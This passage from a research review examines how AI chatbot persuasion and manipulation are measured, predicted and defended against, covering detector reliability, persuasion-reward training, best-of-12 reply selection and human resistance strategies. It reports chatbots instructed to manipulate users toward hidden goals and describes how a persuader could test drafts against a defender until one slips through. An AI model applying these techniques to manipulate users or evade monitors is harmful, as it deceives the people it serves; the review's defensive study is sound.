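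But the labels may be much less reliable than that. Two people who labelled the tactics in 98 PUPPET turns chose the same one 55% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.47). In Smith and colleagues' DISARM, which reuses PUPPET's agent, a language-model classifier barely agreed with human labels (kappa 0.01 to 0.11). If the reliability of the labels were 0.05 and that of the belief shifts 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.08. The near-zero results would then mostly reflect the detectors' errors and be almost no evidence about whether the tactics work.

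A detector also can't explain differences in outcomes if it gives nearly every conversation the same label. Suppose flagged conversations move people 5 points further than others. The correlation would be about 0.15 if the detector flagged half of the PUPPET conversations, but only 0.07 if it flagged 95% of them. The same problem may affect *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, which found no association between sycophancy and opinion change after adjusting for people's earlier opinions. Sycophancy was so widespread that there may have been too few conversations without it for a useful comparison.

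Absolute shift counts any change in belief, even when a neutral chatbot caused it by setting out the pros and cons, or when people moved away from the chatbot's aim. If honest advice moved people as far as manipulation did, even a perfect manipulation detector would have zero correlation with the size of the shift. The table therefore doesn't test whether a particular tactic works. It tests whether people move further in conversations that a detector flags, which is what a developer using transcripts as a proxy would need to know.

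### What the predictors add to the starting rating

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, so the models seem to have done far better than the detectors.

However, the comparison is unfair. The predictors had to get the direction of the shift right as well as its size, and only they received the starting rating. That rating alone helps predict the shift. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall by 95. Also, someone who happens to set the slider unusually high the first time will probably set it lower the second time, even if the conversation had no effect (regression to the mean). Both effects tend to make high ratings fall and low ratings rise, so a forecast that ignored the conversation and moved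 everyone towards the middle would do fairly well.

A short calculation shows how well. Let X be the starting rating, Y the final rating and D the shift, Y − X. If ratings are equally spread out before and after the conversation, then

cov(X, D) = cov(X, Y) − var(X) = −var(D) / 2

corr(X, D) = −SD(D) / (2 × SD(X))

In PUPPET, the standard deviation of the shift is about 22.4 points. If the starting ratings had a standard deviation of 25, their correlation with the shift would be −0.45, so a forecast based on them alone would have a correlation of 0.45 with the shift. The next table compares this forecast with the models. The first three rows are calculated, and the last column is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

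| Forecast | Correlation with shift | Average error (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | None | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| Starting rating alone, if its SD is 30 | 0.37 | – | 20.8 |
| Starting rating alone, if its SD is 25 | 0.45 | – | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 |

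A standard deviation of 25 to 30 would be normal on a scale from 0 to 100. It was about 20 in Smith and colleagues' experiment, but they steered participants towards the statements those participants believed least, which narrows the range. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumption that ratings are equally spread before and after the conversation. If the standard deviation grew from 25 to 28, the starting rating alone would reach only 0.31.

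So the starting rating could account for most or all of the predictors' score. Shen and colleagues conclude that the conversations themselves carry information about belief change, but they did not compare the models with a forecast from the starting rating alone. One easy way to do this would be to give the models the same prompt without the transcript. Gemini and Llama also had slightly larger average errors than a forecast that nobody's belief would change, which is another reason to doubt the conclusion.

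Some evidence suggests that the models used the conversation. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54 when the chatbot had a harmful aim and used the participant's profile. All four models did worst, at 0.18 to 0.34, when the chatbot used the profile for a beneficial aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt manipulation has more predictable effects. But each version had only about 170 participants, so these correlations are uncertain by more than 0.1 either way, and starting beliefs may have varied more in some groups than in others.

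Including participants' demographic details and personality scores made little difference. It changed the correlation by less than 0.01 for three of the models and raised DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.42. This fits the earlier finding from debate.org that language models make poor use of such information.

### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied how manipulative the persuader was in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, investment and health supplements. One group talked to a Gemini 3 Pro chatbot instructed to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. A second group talked to a version that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and that was told not to deceive people or invent facts. A control group read one-sided flip cards.

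A language-model judge checked the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group). It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. The policy outcomes were still similar. The percentages below come from the published counts and odds ratios.

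| Policy outcome | Flip cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |

None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. Unlike the PUPPET result, this one can't be due to a lack of variation in tactics. If cues occurred independently, five replies would include at least one cue 84% of the time with instructions to manipulate and 37% of the time without them.

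The extra manipulation may still have had an effect. The share of people who changed sides differed by about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the true advantage could be as large as 9 points. The outcome measures are also coarse. For example, a person who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having changed sides, but one who moves from 10 to 45 does not.

Across all three topics, the two chatbots differed significantly in 3 of 12 comparisons, and each time the one instructed to manipulate was more effective. The largest difference was in health, where 55% of people switched their preferred supplement after talking to the manipulative chatbot, compared with 41% for the other. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether cues caused the differences in health and finance. Freedom to deceive might have caused them instead.

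The researchers also looked at individual cues. Fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the chatbot wanted, while maligning others and sowing doubt about people's sources of information were associated with more. These associations are fragile for several reasons:

- The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. With eight cues and four outcomes there could be up to 32, and one or two would be significant by chance.
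- They revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.
- The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones, and its agreement with experts on a small sample of those was poor (alpha 0.15).
- The chatbot may have turned to fear or guilt after meeting resistance, in which case the resistance would explain both the cue and the lack of change.

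Moore and colleagues found the opposite for emotion in general. They sorted 84 participants into two groups, and those in the group whose beliefs changed more tended to have received more emotional appeals, after adjustment for starting belief.

The chatbots also used cues more often when a language model played the participant. They used cues in 64.5% of replies with instructions to manipulate and in 22.3% without such instructions, more than twice the rates with real people. A developer who measured propensity only on simulated users would therefore overestimate how often real users encounter these cues.

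### Forty-one strategies and a donation

Researchers can use donations to check whether tactics predict persuasion without relying on belief ratings. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) reanalysed the 1,017 donation dialogues from *Persuasion for Good*, using three open-weight language models to label all 10,600 persuader turns with 41 strategies in 11 categories. *Persuasion for Good* had tested ten strategies on 252 dialogues and found one significant association, without correcting for multiple tests.

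Targets donated in 53.6% of the dialogues. After correction, none of the 11 categories was significantly associated with donating. A model using only the categories had a pseudo R² of about 0.015, where 0 means it predicts no better than the overall donation rate and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Given one dialogue that led to a donation and one that did not, the model would rank the first higher 58% of the time.

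Adding the target's sentiment and interest during the conversation raised the pseudo R² to about 0.08, which is still low. This result also isn't purely a forecast, because a target who sounds keen may already have decided to give.

Among the individual strategies, guilt induction and reciprocity stood out. Targets donated in 32.7% of dialogues with guilt induction and 56.0% of those without it. They donated in 72.2% of dialogues with reciprocity, such as an offer to match the donation, and 52.2% of those without it. The guilt result held up with all three labelling models, although they often disagreed about what counted as guilt, and only 16 dialogues received the guilt label from all three. The reciprocity result was significant with two of the three models.

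The 23-point gap is large, but guilt appeared in only about a tenth of the dialogues, so it can't explain most donation decisions. Guilt may not have caused the gap either. The donation rate was 45.9% when guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 34.3% when it appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it appeared late. Only the late group differed significantly from dialogues without guilt. We would expect this pattern if persuaders turned to guilt once the target seemed likely to refuse, a possibility Petrova and colleagues acknowledge. The direction of cause is also unclear for reciprocity, since offering to match a donation makes most sense when the other person seems willing to give.

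Akbulut and colleagues' result for guilt is in the same direction, but it isn't conclusive, because both studies' results could reflect how a persuader responds to resistance.

The low pseudo R² also has limits as evidence. The average dialogue used four or five strategies, and the most common category, appeals to norms and values, appeared in 72% of dialogues. Recording only whether a category was present leaves out its timing, wording and how well it suited the target. Pairs of labelling models agreed only moderately on the exact strategy (kappa 0.38 to 0.54), which would make any real association look weaker. Threats and urgency made up 0.2% of turns, so the study can't show whether heavy pressure works.

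### When researchers assign the strategy

Randomly assigning tactics avoids the problem of persuaders adapting to resistance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which AI models tried to win support for real petitions. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies, such as arousing emotion, helping people plan how they would act, or giving information about the issue.

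The choice of strategy made a large difference to attitudes, with effects on support for the petition ranging from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The weak correlations elsewhere therefore do not show that all persuasive methods are equally effective. The choice mattered less for behaviour, as all eight strategies increased petition signing by 16 to 24 percentage points compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. Information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

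The effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of 0.18 across the eight strategies and, in the first experiment, 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. With so few points, neither figure rules out a fairly strong relationship. The information prompt is better evidence that a method can change minds without being especially good at producing action, because it showed that pattern in both experiments. Even a perfect predictor of belief change might therefore predict people's actions poorly.

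Attitude change correlates with one measurable feature of the text, the density of fact-checkable claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counted these claims in 91,000 conversations and found a correlation of 0.76 between their density and persuasion, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The interval is wide because the correlation compares a few prompts rather than thousands of individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that claim density also predicted how persuasive humans were.

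That 0.76 is not comparable with PUPPET's 0.137, because it is based on averages over many people, which remove most of the noise. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. If the number of claims per conversation had a standard deviation of 10, and individual belief shifts had a standard deviation of 22 points, as in PUPPET, the correlation across individuals would be only about 0.14. A text feature can therefore help compare two chatbots even if it barely helps predict how one person will react.

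The output of current manipulation detectors is not a substitute for measuring people's beliefs before and after a conversation. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that tactics have no effect, and it hasn't yet shown that language models predict belief shift better than the starting rating does. A low rate of flagged messages is also weak evidence that a chatbot has little influence, because a detector designed to flag guilt or scarcity would miss a long series of factual claims. In the investment conversation, the reply about inflation might change the man's beliefs more than the Friday deadline, even though a good manipulation detector would be right not to flag it.

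## How the goal of countering persuasion differs from predicting it

Even a success predictor that was always right could not be a defender on its own. It might correctly forecast that the chatbot's reply about inflation would raise the man's rating by 15 points and that the Friday deadline would raise it by 4. A defender also has to decide which of those changes to prevent, and the forecast provides no basis for that decision.

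### Three objectives

Let Δ be the belief shift that a message causes, and let Δ̂ be the shift that a success predictor expects. The goals of a forecaster, a persuader and a defender are then:

Forecaster: minimise the average of (Δ̂ − Δ)²

Persuader: choose the message m that maximises g × Δ̂(m)

Defender: choose the action a that minimises h × U(a) + b × J(a)

For the persuader, g is +1 if the goal is to raise the rating and −1 if the goal is to lower it. For the defender, U(a) is the unjustified change that still happens after action a, and J(a) is the justified change that the action prevents. The weight h is the harm from each point of unjustified change, and b is the harm from losing each point of justified change.

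A persuader wants to shift the target's belief in a particular direction, so a model that predicts how far each message will shift it provides most of what the persuader needs. The predictions don't have to be accurate, because a model that overestimated every shift by the same amount would still identify the most effective message. A defender has to work out how much of each shift is justified, and a rating of the target's belief doesn't measure that.

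### Two messages to the same investor

Suppose the point about inflation is sound and the Friday deadline is false, with expected shifts of 15 and 4 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, let h and b both equal 1, and assume that a message has no effect if the defender stops it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| What the defender stops | Unjustified change let through | Justified change blocked | Total cost |
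|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the evidence | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Only the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both messages | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The forecaster ranks the message with evidence first, and a persuader that could send only one message would choose it too. The defender should let that message through and block the one with the deadline. If the defender instead blocked every message with a predicted shift above 10 points, it would get the worst result in the table, worse than doing nothing.

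This could easily happen, because informative messages are often the most persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared eight instructions to persuaders. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. An alarm based on predicted success would therefore go off most often in conversations full of facts.

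### When a larger predicted shift should come first

Warnings can do harm too, because they interrupt the man, and he may ignore them if he sees too many. Suppose a warning does 3 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than that. Suppose also that the chatbot falsely claims that the fund has never had a losing year, and that this claim has an expected shift of 12 points. The table shows the harm from each false message, which is h times its expected shift.

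| What the man is risking | Harm per point (h) | False deadline (4 points) | False record (12 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50, which he can withdraw | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| £5,000, which he can withdraw | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| £5,000, locked in for five years | 5 | 20 | 60 |

The claim about the fund's record justifies a warning whether £50 or £5,000 is at stake, but the other message justifies one only at £5,000. If the man will read only one warning, it should be about the fund's record in all three cases. Predicted success is a good way to prioritize messages that the defender already considers unjustified, provided that each point of change does similar harm.

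The order can reverse if the harm per point differs. The deadline might make him pay on Friday before he has talked to anyone, while the claim about the record leaves him time to check it. If h were 5 for the deadline and 1 for the record, the harms would be 20 and 12, so the deadline should come first despite its smaller expected shift.

A defender is rarely certain that a message is unjustified. Let p be the probability that it is, s its expected shift and c the cost of stepping in. The defender should step in if

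s × [p × h − (1 − p) × b] > c

Suppose p is 0.9 for the deadline and 0.05 for the evidence, with h and b both equal to 1. For the deadline, the part in brackets is 0.8, and multiplying by 4 gives 3.2, just above the threshold of 3 for stepping in. For the evidence, it is −0.9, and multiplying by 15 gives −13.5. When the part in brackets is negative, a larger expected shift is a stronger reason to leave the message alone.

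The part in brackets is positive only when p is greater than b / (b + h). With equal weights, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 20% if unjustified change is four times as bad as blocking justified change, and to 5% if it is 19 times as bad. At higher ratios, the defender might start blocking the sound point about inflation. High stakes justify more caution, but a more cautious defender also blocks more good advice unless it can tell the two kinds of message apart. "Training and testing language models to resist persuasion" measures a defender's caution (bias) separately from its ability to tell the messages apart (sensitivity).

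### Consequences for design

Ratings before and after a conversation are enough to score a forecaster, but they can be insufficient for judging a defence, which should reduce unjustified change without blocking justified change. In the DISARM experiment, Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw disclosures about its tactics and incentives moved 78% less towards that aim. This is good evidence that the disclosures reduced unjustified change, but because every participant faced a harmful chatbot, the experiment couldn't measure how much justified change they would block. An interface that made people distrust everything might have scored just as well. A fuller test would add a chatbot that gives sound advice and measure how much the disclosures reduce its influence.

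Errors also matter differently for the two goals. Squared error is the same for an overestimate of 10 points as for an underestimate of 10, and it gives the most weight to large misses. A forecaster that predicted no shift from the deadline would add 16 to its total squared error, while one that predicted 5 points for the evidence instead of 15 would add 100. Training a model to minimize squared error therefore does little to make it accurate on small pushes, even when those are the ones a defender should stop.

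Timing matters more for a defender than for a forecaster, because the defender has to act before the man transfers his money. A researcher can score a forecaster's predictions at any time, including after the conversation has ended.

Like a manipulation detector, a defender needs facts from outside the conversation, and people's reactions are a poor substitute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so training a predictor on belief ratings would do little to teach it to tell them apart. A defender would have to look up the fund's terms and past returns.

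Finally, a persuader can adapt to a defender, which isn't a problem for a forecaster that only observes conversations. If the persuader can test messages against the defender, it can choose the most persuasive one that gets through. Suppose the defender catches 90% of manipulative messages and the persuader writes 12 manipulative drafts. If the defender's misses are independent, there is a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) that at least one draft gets through. The defender would probably catch or miss similar drafts together, which would lower that figure, but its recall on ordinary transcripts would still overstate how well it works against such a persuader.

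### How a forecast makes a better persuader

A persuader can use a model of the target to decide what to say next. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a target's intentions, attitude and beliefs from the conversation and uses them to choose among nine persuasive strategies. An attempt succeeds if the target's attitude moves towards the persuader's goal. The training data also include a list of the target's objections, and each objection stays on the list until the conversation resolves it. In the investment conversation, the list would include the man's fear of losing his money, which would show the persuader what to work on. A defender could use the same list to point out that the chatbot brought up the deadline without first addressing that fear.

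Developers can also turn belief shift into a reward, the score that a model learns to increase during training. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade a larger one with 8 billion. The target chose a position from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the reward was

r = v(after) − v(before)

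where v is the value of the target's position to the persuader. Moving the target from 3 to 5 earns +2, and moving it from 3 to 2 earns −1.

The design draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about how a sender can influence a rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal. In the standard theory, the receiver knows how the sender chooses its signals and takes that into account. But the design's reward depends only on the target's final position, regardless of whether the claim is true, so it does not penalize false messages.

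Training raised the average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained persuader also did better against two models it had not trained with, though only by about 0.06 points against Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of target mattered more than the training did. Before training, the persuader moved the Llama target by 0.21 points and a Mistral target by 1.34.

A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't identify which messages worked. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, therefore added a reward after every turn. Their simulated target was a language model with a hidden psychological profile, and the scenarios included financial advice. After each exchange, the researchers asked the target three yes-or-no questions outside the conversation, such as whether it was more open to the proposal than before.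 For each question they subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", then averaged the results into a belief score, B, between −1 and 1. The reward for turn t was

(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

A message that raised B from −0.4 to 0.2 would earn 0.3. The persuader also received a final reward based on the target's decision and a judge's rating of the persuader's strategy.

When the researchers gave the per-turn reward a weight of 0.5, the persuader won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% without the reward. At a weight of 1, the persuader still made the target more receptive but won full agreement in only 30.0% of scenarios. Belief shift can therefore be a misleading reward even for a persuader, if the goal is to get a decision.

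The trained persuader usually opened with questions about the target's concerns, then moved to detailed plans and requests for commitment. A detector that looks for appeals to guilt or scarcity would probably not flag these ordinary sales techniques. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about whether the target feels pressured, so that training could penalise pressure. That might discourage the remark about the man's family, but it would do less to discourage a false claim that he believes without feeling pressured.

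Both of these experiments used language models as targets, so the persuaders may have learned what moves models rather than people. Moore and colleagues found that two ordinary simulated targets shifted more when a claim was simply repeated than when they were given GPT-5's arguments. A persuader trained against such a target would learn to repeat itself. Liu and colleagues guard against this by instructing their target to resist any strategy the persuader uses more than twice without progress, but they haven't tested the result on people.

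### Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides the strongest evidence that a success predictor can help persuade people. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from an earlier experiment and split each into partial conversations ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the full conversation's persuasive effect from each partial one. This produced a reward model, which scores possible replies.

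In the next experiment, whenever a participant sent a message, a language model wrote 12 candidate replies. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This method applies the persuader's objective directly. It doesn't change the model that writes the replies, so it also works with a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain.

| Study | Target | Measure | Without the added method | With it |
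|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and You, reward for change in position | A language model | Gain on a 7-point scale | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Liu and colleagues, reward after every turn | A language model | Full agreement | 35.8% | 52.5% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, best reply, open models | UK adults | Points out of 100 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, best reply, commercial models | UK adults | Points out of 100 | 9.8 | 10.4 |

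The last row combines two experiments, the second of which used 20 candidate replies instead of 12. The researchers think the gain was smaller for commercial models because their candidate replies were more alike. The method raised the smallest open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

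This experiment also helps answer whether predictors learn anything beyond the target's starting rating, which the PUPPET data left open. All 12 candidates were for the same person at the same point in the conversation, so the starting rating couldn't explain why one was better than another. The reward model must have learned something about which messages persuade. Part of this may have been a preference for facts, since its choices added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation to the open models' output. But at the study's average of 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain.

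Selecting replies this way also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. This was unintended, but the reward model's score did not reward accuracy. The loss is small, and the study found no sign that false claims made the conversations persuasive. A defender's objective would still include any unjustified change in people's views that false claims caused, which the persuader's objective does not take into account.

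### The case for building predictors anyway

The best reason to build predictors of persuasive success is to audit chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believe are the same size and differ only in their later training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Users could not easily have noticed either change.

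Testing every update on people would be expensive. If individual belief shifts have a standard deviation of 22.4 points, as in PUPPET, an auditor would need about 640 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.5 points. A predictor could instead score thousands of conversations from each version, and the auditor could then test on people only the updates that changed the average prediction.

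Such an audit would still need regular checks against real ratings. Shen and colleagues found that some language models systematically overestimate belief shifts and others underestimate them. A predictor's constant error cancels out when an auditor compares two versions of a chatbot, unless the new version persuades in a way that changes that error.

The auditor also has to know what the chatbot is trying to achieve. Akbulut and colleagues set the chatbot's goal themselves, so they could count how many people came to agree with it. An auditor without the chatbot's instructions might know that people's beliefs had changed, but not whether those beliefs had moved towards a hidden aim.

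Predictors could also help decide which flagged conversations human reviewers should read first. Suppose reviewers can read a tenth of them. If predicted and actual shifts followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.46, as GPT-4o's did in PUPPET, the tenth with the highest predictions would have moved people about 18 points further than average. But GPT-4o had each person's starting rating, which ordinary chat logs lack. With a correlation of 0.2, the advantage would be about 8 points, which could still be worthwhile. Reviewers should also consider how likely each change is to be unjustified and how much harm it could do, or they would spend their time on conversations in which good advice persuaded someone.

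Auditors could limit misuse by publishing only averages over many conversations, because a persuader needs a score for each draft. This would mainly hinder people without data of their own. A company with a popular chatbot could still train its own predictor on what customers buy after talking to the chatbot.

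## How people resist persuasion and how resistance is modelled

People have their own defences against persuasion, and a badly designed defender could interfere with them. The man with £5,000 might wonder why the chatbot keeps mentioning the Summit Fund, dispute the deadline, distrust the company, or remind himself why he keeps his money in savings. Psychologists have studied all of these responses, usually by measuring whether people kept their original view, which doesn't show whether they were right to keep it.

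### Ordinary defences

Wondering about the chatbot's motive draws on persuasion knowledge, which *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) defines as people's beliefs about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. Recognising a tactic can change what a message means. If the man suspects that the chatbot earns commission, he sees the Friday deadline as part of a sales pitch rather than as news.

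This defence takes effort, and Fransen and Fennis point out in *Comparing the Impact of Explicit and Implicit Resistance Induction Strategies* that people often lack the mental capacity or motivation to act on a warning about persuasive intent. The defence also requires a clue to the motive, such as a defender's disclosure of the commission.

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, group people's defences into four kinds:

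- avoidance, such as leaving the room during adverts
- contesting the message's content (counter-arguing), its source or its tactics
- biased processing, such as giving unwelcome information less weight
- empowerment, which includes recalling reasons for one's existing view (attitude bolstering) and insisting that nothing will change it

One account proposes three motives for resisting persuasion: concern about deception, reluctance to change, and a feeling that one's freedom is under threat. Only the concern about deception has much to do with whether the message deserves belief. People who feel pressured sometimes do the opposite of what they are told, even when the advice is in their interest. Rewarding a defender for any increase in resistance could therefore make people stubborn.

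Questioning the source is easy because it requires only one judgment, but it is imprecise. When DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, ChatGPT became 28% less effective at correcting their misconceptions about economic policy. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports the opposite failure in two experiments with 1,223 people. Discrediting AI as a source beforehand lowered participants' general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article.

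### Supplying people with counterarguments

The evidence on counter-arguing is mixed. Jacks and Cameron (2003) found that it was the most effective way to resist a message, while attitude bolstering was common but did not predict resistance. Cameron, Jacks and O'Brien (2002) found nearly the reverse in *An Experimental Examination of Strategies for Resisting Persuasion*, where they supplied the responses themselves.

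In one experiment, 72 students who supported the death penalty heard a four-minute speech against it. They then copied out four sentences, supposedly as handwriting samples for research on lie detection. The table shows how far their support fell on a 9-point scale, adjusted for how much they agreed with the sentences.

| Sentences copied | Fall in support |
|---|---|
| Neutral statements | 3.43 |
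| Counterarguments | 2.66 |
| Attacks on the speaker | 2.37 |
| Reasons for the existing view | 1.61 |
| Assertions of confidence | 1.40 |
| Expressions of anger or irritation | 0.89 |

Only the last three differed significantly from the neutral statements. The researchers suspected that copying counterarguments had stopped students from thinking of their own, so they played the speech to 30 more people, who copied nothing and listed their own thoughts. Support in this group fell by only 0.90 points.

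That fits their explanation, but each of the original groups had only about 12 people, and the researchers added the extra group later. A defender that gives the man a list of rebuttals may still help him less than one that asks him what he makes of the deadline. Anger's success is also a concern, because anger can block a good argument as easily as a bad one. The speech, for example, included the risk of executing an innocent person, which is a real reason to reconsider.

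In *Let me think about it*, Valli and Nai (2022) studied eight resistance strategies among 528 Americans who read a counterargument tailored to their view on a political issue. The overall effort people put into resisting explained who held firm, especially when they thought carefully about the message, but no single strategy explained it. If that is right, getting people to engage may matter more than which strategy they use.

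### RESPER's seven strategies

Most detectors label the persuader's messages, but *RESPER* (Dutt, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) labels the target's replies. It uses 530 of the donation dialogues from *Persuasion for Good* and 800 dialogues in which a buyer and a seller bargain over an item advertised online. It labels both sides of the bargaining dialogues, because each side resists the other's price.

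The researchers adapted seven strategies from the psychological literature, including Fransen and colleagues' review:

| Strategy | Example from the donation dialogues | Share of targets' utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Source derogation (doubting the charity) | "My money probably won't go to the right place" | 2.2% |
| Counter-argument | "There are other people who are richer" | 2.3% |
| Personal choice | "I prefer to volunteer my time" | 2.5% |
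| Information inquiry | "What percentage of the money goes to the children?" | 7.2% |
| Self-pity (citing one's own circumstances) | "I have my own children" | 1.6% |
| Hesitance | "I might have to wait until my check arrives" | 1.8% |
| Self-assertion (refusing without a reason) | "Not today" | 0.9% |

The other 81.6% of utterances contained no strategy. In the bargaining dialogues, Dutt and colleagues kept the label for information inquiry but did not count it as resistance, because buyers normally ask about an item. Such questions may not be resistance in donation dialogues either, since someone who asks where the money goes may be deciding whether to give.

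To develop the labels, four of the researchers annotated three donation dialogues at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions. After four rounds, Fleiss' kappa was 0.787. Three researchers reached 0.790 on the bargaining dialogues after five rounds. They then divided up the remaining dialogues, with one person labelling each. The agreement is good, but the researchers calculated it after each round, so the final figure for donations is probably based on three dialogues, which may not have contained any examples of self-assertion.

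### The hierarchical model

RESPER is hierarchical because it processes the words in each utterance first and then the sequence of utterances. BERT, a pretrained language model, represents each word as a list of numbers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries information from one word to the next, processes the words in both directions, and an attention layer gives more weight to the relevant words. The model combines the results into a single list of numbers for the utterance, uⱼ.

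A second GRU reads the utterances in order and produces a memory of the conversation so far, hⱼ. Another attention layer picks out relevant earlier utterances and produces aⱼ. The model combines all three:

vⱼ = tanh(W[aⱼ; hⱼ; uⱼ] + b)

Training determines W and b, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. A final layer turns vⱼ into a probability for each of the seven strategies and for "no strategy". The second GRU does not use later utterances, so the model could run during a conversation.

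The model's macro F1 was 0.558 on the donation dialogues and 0.662 on the bargaining dialogues. The donation score is well above the 0.11 or so that always answering "no strategy" would get, but the model's most common error was still to miss resistance altogether. Without the earlier conversation, the scores fell to 0.522 and 0.649. The 3.6-point drop for donations is larger than the one-point gain from context that Chen, Ghosal and colleagues found for persuaders' strategies in the same corpus. One likely reason is that the meaning of a reply such as "not today" depends heavily on what the persuader has just asked.

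### Which strategies went with which outcomes

Dutt and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome from the sequence of strategies. For donations, the target's resisting strategies gave a macro F1 of 0.618, the persuader's strategies gave 0.588, and both together gave 0.646. They conclude that the target's strategies predict the outcome better than the persuader's. The gap is small, though, and one of the target's strategies is an explicit refusal to donate, which partly reveals the outcome.

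For bargaining, the outcome was whether the seller got a better than median price, measured by

r = (sale price − buyer's target price) / (listed price − buyer's target price)

If a seller lists a lamp at £100 and sells it for £80 to a buyer who hoped to pay £60, r is 0.5. Buyers' strategies predicted negotiation outcomes with a macro F1 of 0.618, compared with 0.462 for sellers' strategies.

A logistic regression then related the frequency of each strategy to the outcome. A positive number in the next table means that more frequent use of the strategy was associated with a refusal to donate or a high price for the seller. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

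| Strategy | Target's use and refusal | Buyer's use and high price | Seller's use and high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assertion | 0.84* | −0.58* | −0.04 |
| Hesitance | 0.34 | 0.33* | 0.27 |
| Information inquiry | 0.18* | 0.09 | −0.70 |
| Personal choice | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Self-pity | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.31 |
| Source derogation | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.46 |
| Counter-argument | −0.01 | −0.26 | 0.43* |
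| No strategy | −0.01 | 0.29* | −0.14 |

If frequency means the number of uses, each extra self-assertion multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 2.3 (e^0.84). This is expected given how the researchers defined the strategy. The result for information inquiry is more interesting because a question doesn't reveal the decision. Dutt and colleagues suggest that targets use the answers to justify refusing, for example by saying that they would rather help children in their own country. Alternatively, people who were already reluctant may ask more questions.

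Counter-arguing had almost no relation to refusing a donation, even though it was the most effective defence in Jacks and Cameron's study. In the bargaining dialogues, sellers who counter-argued tended to get better prices, but counter-arguing had no clear relation to the outcome for buyers. Buyers who hesitated tended to pay more, perhaps because a buyer who asks "would you take $50?" still wants the item. The table contains 24 tests, so about one would be significant by chance.

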